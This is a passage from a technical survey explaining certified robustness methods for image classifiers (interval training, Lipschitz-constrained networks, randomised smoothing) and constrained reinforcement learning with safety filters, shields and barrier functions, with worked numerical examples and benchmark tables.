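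The worst-case scores combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for all the others. Training on these scores from the start was unstable, so κ, the weight on the ordinary loss, started at 1, and ε, the size of the allowed perturbation, started at 0. κ then fell slowly to 1/2, and ε rose slowly to its target.

They also bounded the difference between two scores directly, which avoids the precision lost by bounding each score separately. For example, if the scores are 2h and h, with h between 0 and 1, separate bounds give a minimum difference of 0 − 1 = −1. Subtracting first gives h, which is never negative.

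The method lowered the best proved error rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 78.22% to 67.96%, a certified accuracy of about 32%. Later work has surpassed that figure, but most newer approaches still use this method as a component.

### Why loose bounds often train better

Interval arithmetic usually gives the loosest bound available, so its success surprised people. It works partly because the network changes during training until the bound fits it. In the example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 4 on the square, although the true maximum is 2. The simpler network y = 2·ReLU(x1) gives the same output wherever x1 is at least as large as the absolute value of x2, and interval arithmetic finds its maximum of 2 exactly. Interval training pushes the weights towards networks like the second, in which little cancels. This makes the network less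 flexible, because the second network can't match the first everywhere. At x1 = 0, x2 = 1, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

Tighter bounds can also be harder to optimise. In CROWN, the slope of a ReLU's lower line switches from 0 to 1 once its input range extends further above zero than below it. Both ranges in the example network run from −2 to 2, which is exactly at the switching point. Adding −0.01 to each ReLU's input gives slope 0 and a lower bound on y of 0, while adding +0.01 gives slope 1 and a lower bound of −1.98. Gradient descent works poorly on a loss that jumps like this, whereas interval bounds change smoothly with the weights. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes the poor results of tighter relaxations in training to such discontinuities.

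Intervals have limits that training cannot remove. Suppose a network with one hidden layer exactly computes a function of one input that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2. As x increases, each hidden ReLU's contribution to the output either never falls or never rises. Let U(x) be the sum of the contributions that never fall, plus any constant term, and let D(x) be the sum of the rest.

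- Interval arithmetic takes every contribution at its lowest, so its lower bound on the output is U(0) + D(2).
- The output at x = 0 is U(0) + D(0) = 0, so this bound equals D(2) − D(0).
- From x = 1 to x = 2 the output falls by 1. U cannot fall, so D must fall by at least 1.

The lower bound is therefore −1 or lower for every choice of weights, while the true minimum is 0. A specification such as "the output never goes below −0.5" is true, but one interval calculation can't prove it. Passing the output through one more ReLU solves this case, but interval errors generally grow with depth. De Palma also cites a theoretical finding that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions.

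### Mixing attacks with bounds

Pure interval training tends to restrict a network so much that it becomes inaccurate. Because the verifier proves the guarantee after training, the training loss doesn't have to be a valid bound, and later methods use losses that aren't.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues, first runs an attack and then computes interval bounds only on a small box around the point the attack found. The box stays inside the allowed region but covers just a fraction of it, so the interval errors have less room to grow. MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, averages two losses:

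- (1 − w) × (loss on the attacked image) + w × (loss from the interval bound)

With the numbers used earlier, 0.31 and 1.31, a weight w of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.41. In practice, w can be very small. Melis and colleagues, whose method has a similar weight, tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered the weight, ordinary accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose for a while, then collapsed. It seems that a network needs some interval training to be provable, but a small amount is enough.

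Both 2026 methods first train a teacher network on attacks, which makes it accurate but practically impossible to certify, and then train a second network partly to imitate it. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the second network to match the teacher's internal features, while AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, trains it to match the teacher's output probabilities on attacked images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.08% of the images, compared with 64.41% for MTL-IBP and 55.99% for pure interval training. CC-Dist certified 64.60%, slightly fewer than AD-CERT, but classified more of the unaltered images correctly.

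At 8/255, the same comparison gives 35.28% for pure interval training and 35.84% for AD-CERT, a gain of about half a percentage point from several years of better loss functions. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this radius, which seems plausible because a different kind of network does much better.

### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

SafeOpt needed a Lipschitz constant, a limit K on how much a function changes per unit of distance. This kind of constant also gives robustness certificates with little extra computation. If the correct class's score exceeds another class's by m, and this difference has Lipschitz constant K, the other class cannot score higher at any point within a distance of m/K from the original input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe such certificates as needing only one forward pass.

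A good K is hard to find. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, so the standard method multiplies the layers' constants. In the example network, distance is the largest change to either input. The first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, each of which can change by up to 2 when each input changes by at most 1. The last layer adds two numbers, which can double the change again. A ReLU never magnifies a change, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4.

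The true constant is 2. If both ReLUs are on, y = 2·x1. If only one is on, y is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2. In each case, changing each input by at most 1 changes y by at most 2. Starting from (0, 0), where y = 0, the true constant therefore guarantees that y stays below 2.5 for all changes smaller than 1.25, which is the exact threshold. The product, 4, guarantees this only for changes smaller than 0.625. In a deep network, the factors multiply across layers, which is how the limits for AlexNet reached nearly 800,000.

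Multiplying the layers' constants works better for the same network under ordinary straight-line distance, also called Euclidean or ℓ2 distance. Each layer then has a constant of √2, and the product, 2, is exactly the network's constant. This happens because the first layer rotates or reflects the inputs and stretches them equally in every direction. Matrices that rotate or reflect without stretching are called orthogonal, and they have a constant of exactly 1.

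In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) kept every weight matrix orthogonal throughout training. They replaced the ReLU with a function that takes the absolute value of some of each vector's entries, which leaves the vector's length unchanged. Earlier networks of this kind rarely exceeded a few hundred million parameters and improved little when made larger. LipNeXt reached about two billion parameters, and its results were still improving.

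The limit on the Lipschitz constant has to be built into the network, because training that only encourages a small constant doesn't guarantee one. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalised a network whenever nearby inputs produced outputs that were too far apart. After training on CIFAR-10, 95% of the sampled pairs still broke the requested limit, and the average ratio of output distance to input distance was about 2.5 times too large. The paper therefore claims no certified radius.

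For changes measured pixel by pixel, the best-known design is SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022). It certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, compared with 35.84% for the best ReLU network. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised SortNet's figure to 41.78% by adding generated images to the training data.

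### Randomised smoothing

Every method so far needs a network with a convenient structure, but randomised smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, works with any classifier. It treats the original network f as a black box and builds a new classifier g around it. For an image x, g returns the class that f gives most often when random normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value.

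The certificate is simplest to derive with two classes. Suppose f classifies a share p of the noisy copies of x as "dog", with p above one half. The certificate relies on a bound on how far the share of "dog" answers can fall when an attacker shifts the image by a total distance r.

1. It falls furthest if the "dog" region ends at a flat boundary that the shift approaches head-on. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape is worse.
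2. Measured in the direction of the shift, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ. For a share p of the copies to land on the "dog" side, the boundary must lie σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p.
3. After the shift, the boundary is only σ·Φ⁻¹(p) − r away. The "dog" share remains above one half as long as this distance is positive.

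So g cannot change its answer within the radius

- R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. With more classes, the formula is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the runner-up's share. Replacing q with its largest possible value, 1 − p, gives the simpler formula σ·Φ⁻¹(p) again.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They run f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that class appears. They use the count to compute a lower bound on p, which has a probability of at most α of being too high. If the bound is above one half, they use it in place of p in the formula for R. Otherwise the program abstains.

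In the best possible case, all 100,000 copies agree. If the true share were p, this would happen with probability p^100,000. Setting that equal to α = 0.001 gives

- p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993
- Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 3.81
- R ≈ 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.9

The radius R grows slowly with the number of samples, and a million agreeing copies would give an R of about 2.2. A small share of disagreeing copies has a larger effect, and if 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, R is about 1.15.

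The guarantee holds only with high probability, because an unlucky draw of noise can make the limit on p too high. At α = 0.001, a run on 10,000 test images would produce at most about ten false certificates on average. The guarantee also applies only to g. The original network, f, may still change its answer after a tiny alteration to a clean image, so running it once without noise gives no protection.

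Even g's ordinary predictions are estimates, based on a vote over noisy copies of the photograph. One of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers took 0.15 seconds per photograph with 100 copies and abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change g's true prediction but may bring the vote close enough to a tie that the program abstains.

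### From total change to single pixels

The radius of 1.9 limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. A change of up to ε in each of d values can be as long as ε√d, so a radius R covers all such changes only if ε is at most R/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55, so the best-case radius of 1.9 covers changes of up to about 8.8/255 per value. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the same radius covers changes of only up to 1.25/255 per value.

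Cohen and colleagues showed that no proof using only these vote shares can certify a radius larger than R, because for every change longer than R, some classifier with the same shares changes its answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work with other kinds of noise, which can certify regions of other shapes. Cohen and colleagues also note that larger images can take more noise before their content disappears, so raising σ can recover some of the loss.

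At small radii the loss may not matter much. Changes of 2/255 per value in a CIFAR-10 image have a length of at most 0.43. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) collects results in which the best smoothed classifier certifies 63.4% of images at a length of 0.5, which covers all of these changes. That is close to AD-CERT's 65.08%, although AD-CERT's proofs hold with certainty. Changes of 8/255 can have a length of up to 1.74, but the best smoothed classifier in the same comparison certifies only 46.6% of images at a length of 1.0, and the share keeps falling as the radius grows.

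Converting between per-value limits and Euclidean length also matters for Lipschitz networks. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents a network that certifies 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of Euclidean length 36/255, or 0.14. Its accuracy fell to 21.0% under attacks that change each value by up to 8/255, because such changes can be twelve times as long.

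### Current results and the cost in accuracy

These are leading results for each setting, with the share of unaltered images that the same network classifies correctly. The figures for SortNet are for training without generated images, which raised its certified accuracy to 41.78%:

| Images and allowed change | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per value | AD-CERT (2026) | 79.21% | 65.08% | certain |
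| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | AD-CERT (2026) | 53.69% | 35.84% | certain |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | SortNet (2022) | 54.84% | 40.39% | certain |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 per value | CC-Dist (2026) | 28.62% | 14.12% | certain |
| ImageNet, length 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 57.0% | 41.2% | certain |
| ImageNet, length 1.0 | LipNeXt (2026) | 41.0% | 22.4% | certain |
| ImageNet, length 0.5 | Smoothing with a denoiser (2025) | 79% | 74% | high probability |
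| ImageNet, length 1.0 | Smoothing with a denoiser (2025) | 79% | 64% | high probability |

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues used an interval-trained network to certify about 6% of a version reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the full-size photographs against changes of length up to 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%.

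Smoothing improved so much because researchers learned to remove the noise before classifying. An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy photographs, so Cohen and colleagues had to train theirs on them. Later systems clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and give the result to a powerful existing classifier. The denoiser sometimes puts back the wrong details, so Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for the noise that made it mislead the classifier most and trained the classifier on those cases. This raised certified accuracy at length 0.5 from 68% to 74%, but they measured it on only 100 photographs, so the true figure after this training could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 82%.

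At length 1.0, smoothing certifies almost three times as many ImageNet photographs as LipNeXt. Accepting a 0.1% chance of error per certificate therefore seems to help a great deal, though the comparison is not quite fair. The smoothed system uses a classifier and a diffusion model that other groups had already trained, and it runs both 10,000 times to certify one photograph, while LipNeXt runs once.

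When the guarantee must be certain, networks lose a lot of accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the teacher networks behind AD-CERT classify 88.67% of these images correctly at a radius of 2/255 and 73.55% at 8/255, and the certified networks score about 9 and 20 percentage points lower. At the larger radius, the certified network gets nearly half of the images wrong even without an attack. Smoothing lowers accuracy less, though one of the existing ImageNet classifiers that researchers use for it reaches 88.6% without smoothing, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025).

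### What a pixel radius does not cover

A certified radius covers changes to the numbers in an image file, and many ordinary changes to a scene far exceed it. Shifting a photograph one pixel sideways changes every pixel along a sharp black-and-white edge by the full range, more than 30 times the 8/255 limit. If the edge is 50 pixels tall, 150 values change (three colours per pixel), and the change has a length of about 12, compared with 1.9 in the smoothing example. Rotating the picture a few degrees has a similar effect. Fog that brightens it by a tenth changes each value by about 25/255.

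Wong and Kolter recall that some researchers thought adversarial examples would stop fooling networks under realistic rotation and scaling, until others built examples that still worked. One number describes a rotation, so researchers can write a specification for it. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites a version of smoothing designed for particular image transformations. A certificate from this method covers only the transformations its designers chose, and nobody has a short formula for all the ways rain can change how a street looks.

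The choice of distance measure affects which changes a guarantee covers. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. A limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value excludes this case, because the pixel's values change by more than that, but a limit of 1.9 on the Euclidean length of the whole change includes it, because changing all three colour values of one pixel by their full range gives a length of only 1.73.

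They also show a speed sign on which someone had altered the digit 3, and an unusual but genuine sign from Alaska. A certificate computed for a familiar sign covers only small changes to its pixels, so it does not extend to either of these signs.

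## Constraints and safety filters in deep reinforcement learning, from 2017

The safe exploration methods of the early 2010s worked on small problems, such as a map of Martian terrain or a handful of controller settings. By 2017, researchers were training neural networks with thousands of weights to make simulated robots run, and the older methods did not scale to machines with dozens of joint positions and speeds. Researchers tried two solutions. One trains the policy to keep its expected cost within a limit, which controls only the average. The other lets the policy propose any action and adds a safety filter, which checks each action before the robot takes it and replaces any that could lead out of the safe states. A filter can protect every step, but its builder must already know enough about the environment to predict what an action will do.

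### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents CPO, an algorithm for constrained MDPs, in which the expected total cost must not exceed a budget d. CPO is meant to keep every policy during training within this budget, including the early ones.

The program has to predict the cost of a new policy from data that the old policy collected. This works only while the two behave similarly, since a very different policy would reach states that the old one rarely visited. CPO therefore keeps each new policy inside a "trust region" around the old one. Each update solves this problem:

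- maximise the predicted gain in reward
- subject to: cost of the old policy + predicted change in cost ≤ d
- and: average difference between the old and new policies ≤ δ

The difference between the old and new policies is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state, averaged over the states that the old policy visits.

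The new policy will visit slightly different states, so the predictions are slightly wrong. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the error. If the program solves the problem exactly, then

- cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that gives later costs less weight, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, from choosing one action with the new policy.

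A smaller trust region gives a smaller overshoot, but the bound is very loose. If γ is 0.99, δ is 0.01 and each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the bound allows an overshoot of up to about 1,400·ε. When ε is 0.1, the allowed overshoot is 140, although a policy that is unsafe at every step has a discounted cost of only 100. Guaranteeing an overshoot of at most 1 would require ε to be below about 0.0007.

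Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never exceeds the limit. It replaces the trust region with a penalty on changing the policy, but when γ is close to 1, the penalty is so large that the policy hardly changes.

The loose bound for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) does not apply to the algorithm as implemented. Solving the update exactly takes too much computation for a neural network, so the implementation uses linear approximations of the reward and cost, estimated from samples. It then checks the proposed step against the same samples and shortens it if the check fails. A bad step can still push the policy over the cost limit, in which case CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. To leave a margin, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

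In simulations, CPO kept costs close to the limit. One task rewarded a robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay inside a narrower area. The paper also tested subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. With a multiple of 1, a four-legged robot incurred very high costs, and with a multiple of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method adjusts that multiple, usually written λ, during training. The policy learns to maximise reward minus λ times cost, and after each round the program updates λ:

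- new λ = λ + α × (measured cost − d), or 0 if that is negative

The update raises λ only after the agent has exceeded the limit. If the limit is 25, α is 0.01, and the agent finds a shortcut that earns more reward but raises its cost to 75, λ rises by 0.5 per round until the cost falls. If the cost drops to 20, λ falls by only 0.05 per round, so undoing one round's increase takes ten rounds, during which the agent is more cautious than it needs to be. Once λ is low enough, the agent may return to the shortcut.

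In theory, a Lagrangian method guarantees the limit only for the policy it converges to, so earlier policies can break it. Achiam and colleagues saw this happen with their four-legged robot, which roughly met the limit until about the 350th round of training. Then it learned to run and went well over the limit before λ could adjust.

### Safety Gym

A larger comparison came with OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for robots in cluttered spaces. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes 18 tasks with safety rules, which combine three robots (a simple point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo"), three jobs (reaching a place, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. The obstacles include forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. Their layout changes in every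 episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, and the limit in the experiments was an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Ray and colleagues also recorded the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. They chose it because every unsafe step in training counts as harm, even those within the limit. The limit is generous by that standard, since a car that met it exactly throughout its 10 million training steps would still make 250,000 unsafe ones.

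The table gives averages over the 18 tasks. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore cost, and all figures are relative to PPO:

| Method | Final reward | Final excess over the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

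CPO exceeded the limit on nearly every task, while the Lagrangian methods roughly met it. These results contradicted those of the 2017 paper, which Achiam also co-wrote. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's violations to its approximation errors and inferred that the new tasks were harder. Their tests also left out the learned estimate of upcoming danger, which had almost compensated for those errors in 2017, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to CPO.

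The Lagrangian methods lost at least two thirds of the reward. On the Doggo tasks they achieved at most 5% of PPO's reward, so the robot was safe mainly because it had not learned the tasks.

In a later experiment, reported in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), CPO stayed safe while learning to navigate around obstacles, whereas a Lagrangian method significantly exceeded the limit. CPO's approximations may be good enough for some tasks and not for others, but that is little help to someone who needs to know beforehand whether CPO will stay within the limit.

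### Violations during training in newer benchmarks

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, moved this kind of test onto graphics processors and gave each method 500 million steps per run. They compared seven safety methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian ended within the limit in 23 of the 24 cases but had the highest reward of any safe method in only two. P3O, which increases a penalty when the agent breaks the limit, had the highest reward of any safe method in eight cases but ended within the limit in only 17.

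Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the cost limit during training, which final results don't show, using the easiest level of each task. In one task, a humanoid robot has to run without breaking a speed limit. All four methods ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training, and P3O's average excess over the whole run was larger than the cost limit itself. On two navigation tasks, all four methods exceeded the cost limit noticeably, because the agent first has to discover which behaviour is unsafe.

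One of the four was a Lagrangian method whose λ reacts faster because its updates use the current size of the excess and how quickly it is changing. On every task where either method broke the limit, this one broke it less than ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. But oscillation is still a common problem. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it tested had trouble staying consistently safe near the limit.

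Violation counts can leave out early training, the most dangerous period. *CSPO* (2026) measures how often training rounds exceed the limit, but only after the first 30% of training, by which time the agent has already learned a good deal. The number of repeated runs also matters. Tomilin and colleagues found that with three runs per method, as in the Safety Gym experiments, the uncertainty in a final score averaged about ±40%. This uncertainty probably doesn't explain the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym, because the gap is large and appears across many tasks.

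Ray and colleagues pointed to a more basic obstacle, which is that an algorithm trained only on its own recent experience has to keep encountering unsafe situations to recognize them.

### Checking an action before the car takes it

A safety filter avoids this by using knowledge that someone supplies in advance. Suppose a car is 10 m from a wall and moving towards it at 9.9 m/s. Its brakes can slow it at up to 5 m/s², and its policy picks a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s, so it now needs 9.801 m and has about 20 cm to spare.

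For each action the policy might propose, the filter calculates where the car will be after 0.1 seconds and whether it could still stop from there:

| Proposed action | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.1 m/s | 9.000 m | 10.201 m | blocked |
| Coast | 9.9 m/s | 9.010 m | 9.801 m | blocked |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 9.5 m/s | 9.030 m | 9.025 m | allowed |
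| Brake at 5 m/s² | 9.4 m/s | 9.035 m | 8.836 m | allowed |

After accelerating for a tenth of a second, the car would still be 9 m from the wall, but it would then hit the wall at about 3.5 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

If the policy's proposed action is to accelerate, a simple filter replaces it with full braking. A less intrusive filter replaces it with the closest allowed action, which here is braking at just under 4 m/s².

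The car never hits the wall because it starts in a state from which it can stop before the wall, every allowed action leads to another such state, and full braking is always allowed. These states form an invariant set, like the one for the drone under the ceiling. This proof does not depend on the policy, so it holds even for an untrained network that proposes actions at random.

### Shields built from logical rules

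Many safety rules are more complicated than "don't hit the wall". In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with words such as "always" and "next". In one example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. It tries to learn to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear.

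To build the shield, an engineer also needs a rough model of the tank, called an abstraction. In this model, an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The model can leave out the heater, which has no effect on the safety rules.

A program then treats the rules and the abstraction as a game. The agent's opponent is the environment, which can set any flows within the stated ranges to make the agent break a rule. The program finds every game state from which the agent can avoid this forever, and the shield allows exactly the actions sure to lead to another such state. The game for the tank has 602 states.

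The resulting shield does not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second, with nobody using any water, would add 6 litres. This would raise the level from 93 to 99 litres, but from 94 it would reach 100, which the rule forbids. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that both kinds enforce the rules and that neither blocks more than it must, given the abstraction. A shield that replaces actions must stay in place after training, because the agent never experienced bad consequences from unsafe choices and may have learned to make them.

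### Barrier functions and predictive filters

A game with a few hundred states suits a water tank, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. For such systems, control engineers use a control barrier function, which gives each state a number h that is zero or more exactly in the safe set. For the car, h can be the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop. The filter then allows an action only if

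- the rate at which h falls ≤ α × h

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. When h is large it may fall quickly, but at the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all.

For the car, this limits acceleration to 5·(α·h/v − 1). With α = 1 per second and a speed of 9.9 m/s, h is 10.2 at 20 m from the wall, and the car may still accelerate at up to 0.15 m/s². At 10 m, h is 0.2, and the car must brake at 4.9 m/s² or more. The earlier filter would have let it accelerate at 2 m/s² from 20 m, so this barrier intervenes sooner and more gradually. With α = 10, braking at 4 m/s² is enough at 10 m, almost the same as with the earlier filter. The calculation assumes that the filter acts continuously, so a computer that acts every 0.1 seconds needs some extra margin.

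Finding a suitable h is easy for a car but hard for a walking robot. A predictive filter plans instead of using a formula. It searches for a series of backup actions that could follow the proposed action, keep every rule and end somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill. If it finds such a plan, it allows the action; otherwise, it looks for the smallest change to the action that makes a plan possible. It can also keep the last successful plan to use if a later search fails. This takes far more computation per step than evaluating a formula.

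### Learning with and without a filter

Adding a safety filter only after a policy has been trained in a simulator makes the robot respond differently from the simulator, because the filter keeps changing the policy's actions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tests three ways of including a predictive filter in training. Together they eliminated violations during training, let the agent learn from fewer trials and improved its final performance. They also reduced chattering, which is rapid switching between actions.

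*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two kinds of safety filter on two tasks. A filter that simulated the consequences of each action had no violations in five runs of each task. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of danger had some violations because the network was sometimes wrong, though fewer than either of two baselines. Filtering also sped up learning on one task, since the agent wasted less time on unsafe behaviour, and gave a smaller gain on the other.

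Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, added a filter to an agent that learns Atari video games partly from recorded play. The filter replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, and the agent also ignores forbidden actions when it estimates future rewards. These are average scores in three of the five games they used for comparing safety methods:

| Method | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | Bank Heist |
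|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,894 | 3,124 | 473 |
| Blocking actions only when playing | 2,150 | 3,427 | 613 |
| Lagrangian | 2,450 | 3,946 | 846 |
| Learned classifier as a shield | 2,760 | 3,851 | 937 |
| Guardian | 3,062 | 4,686 | 1,346 |

Guardian scored higher than the unfiltered agent in every game, so safety did not reduce the reward here. This may be partly because losing a life in these games also means losing points, whereas in Safety Gym the unsafe route often earns more reward.

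In a separate test, the median time before the first violation was 9,634 steps with Guardian and 4,156 with the classifier. So violations still occurred, which should be impossible if the filter is on and its list of permitted actions is correct. The paper also has two figures captioned "ready to fill", and its main results give Guardian 7,245 points in Seaquest rather than 3,062. The direction of the result agrees with the other two studies, but I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

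### What a filter needs and what it costs

The car's filter used a braking deceleration of 5 m/s². On a wet road the brakes might deliver only 4 m/s², and the car would need 12.25 m to stop. The filter would still calculate a 20 cm margin, although the car was certain to hit the wall at 4.2 m/s or more. A sensor that overstates the distance by 30 cm would cause the same kind of failure on a dry road.

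Alshiekh and colleagues' theorem about shields also applies only when the real system matches the abstraction. If the inlet lets in 3 litres per second, which the abstraction doesn't allow for, the tank can overflow despite the proof.

A filter also needs a safe backup action. Braking to a stop works in front of a wall, but it may cause a crash in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aeroplane can't stop in the air. Guardian's proof that learning converges assumes that every state has at least one permitted action. This is a strong assumption if the rule covers only the next step. A rule that only forbade touching the wall in the next 0.1 seconds would let the car accelerate until no action could prevent a collision.

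Someone also has to write the rule, and a filter designed only to avoid walls will not protect a pedestrian. Ray and colleagues discuss the similar objection that cost limits merely move the problem of specifying what we want from the reward to the cost. They reply that programs could learn costs from human judgements, and that a rule such as "do not strike a person" stays useful whatever the robot's task.

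With a perfect model, a filter that blocks actions only when safety requires it does not lower the performance of the best safe policy, because that policy never proposes an action the filter would block. Performance falls when the filter has to allow for uncertainty. If the engineer assumes braking of 4 m/s² in case the road is wet, the car may approach the 10 m mark at no more than 8.9 m/s, rather than 10 m/s, even on dry days.

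### Filters that allow for uncertainty

A shield can be less restrictive if it allows a small risk. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) is part of a line of work on shields for environments with random outcomes. A probabilistic shield can use the probabilities of these outcomes to block an action only if the risk of a violation is too high. Its guarantee is then probabilistic and still depends on the model. As Moldovan and Abbeel had pointed out, a small risk per action also adds up over a long run.

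When no model is available, the filter can learn one. *CAPSULE* (2026) corrects actions using a learned model of how a robot moves, and it reduced violations substantially compared with other methods. On a one-legged hopping robot, it had the fewest violations and TRPO-Lagrangian had the most. These experiments don't prove that a violation can't happen, and the counts cover test episodes between updates, not the training steps.

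*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses barrier functions and gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of staying safe in each task. Its agents still violated safety constraints during training, though much less often in the later stages. On a four-legged robot, training took twice as long as with the comparison methods.

Wendl and colleagues combine a filter with a limit on expected cost. Their agent starts with a cautious policy that already meets the limit. At each step, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action and then switches to the cautious policy. Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 18, and the estimate is 8. The total of 26 exceeds the limit, so the cautious policy takes over.

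With high probability, the method provably keeps every episode's policy within the budget for expected cost, even early in training. The proof assumes that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, that the engineer knows limits on how sharply the robot's behaviour can change, and that the cautious policy is safe under every model in the program's initial set of possible models.

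## Exploring safely when the environment is unknown, from 2017

A safety filter with a correct model of the environment can protect even an untrained agent. Without such a model, the agent has to learn how the environment responds to its actions, and its safety depends on facts it has not learned yet.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows the difficulty with a tiny example, which we can picture as two unmarked levers. One gives the agent a point with each pull. The other kills the agent, so it never earns anything again. Suppose the agent pulls the left lever first with probability p. It dies with probability p if the left lever is lethal and 1 − p if the right one is, and at least one of these probabilities is a half or more. Over 1,000 rounds, it therefore loses at least 500 points on average in one of the two cases, compared with an agent that knows which lever is which.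 If it may also leave both levers alone, it can be sure to survive by doing so, but it earns nothing. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent can only find out which lever is lethal by pulling one and risking death.

Researchers call this kind of shortfall regret. They usually count a learning algorithm as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many proofs of such results assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, which is the assumption Moldovan and Abbeel had criticised. Kosoy points out that other proofs divide time into episodes and treat a trap as harmless once the next episode begins.

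### An agent that tries everything

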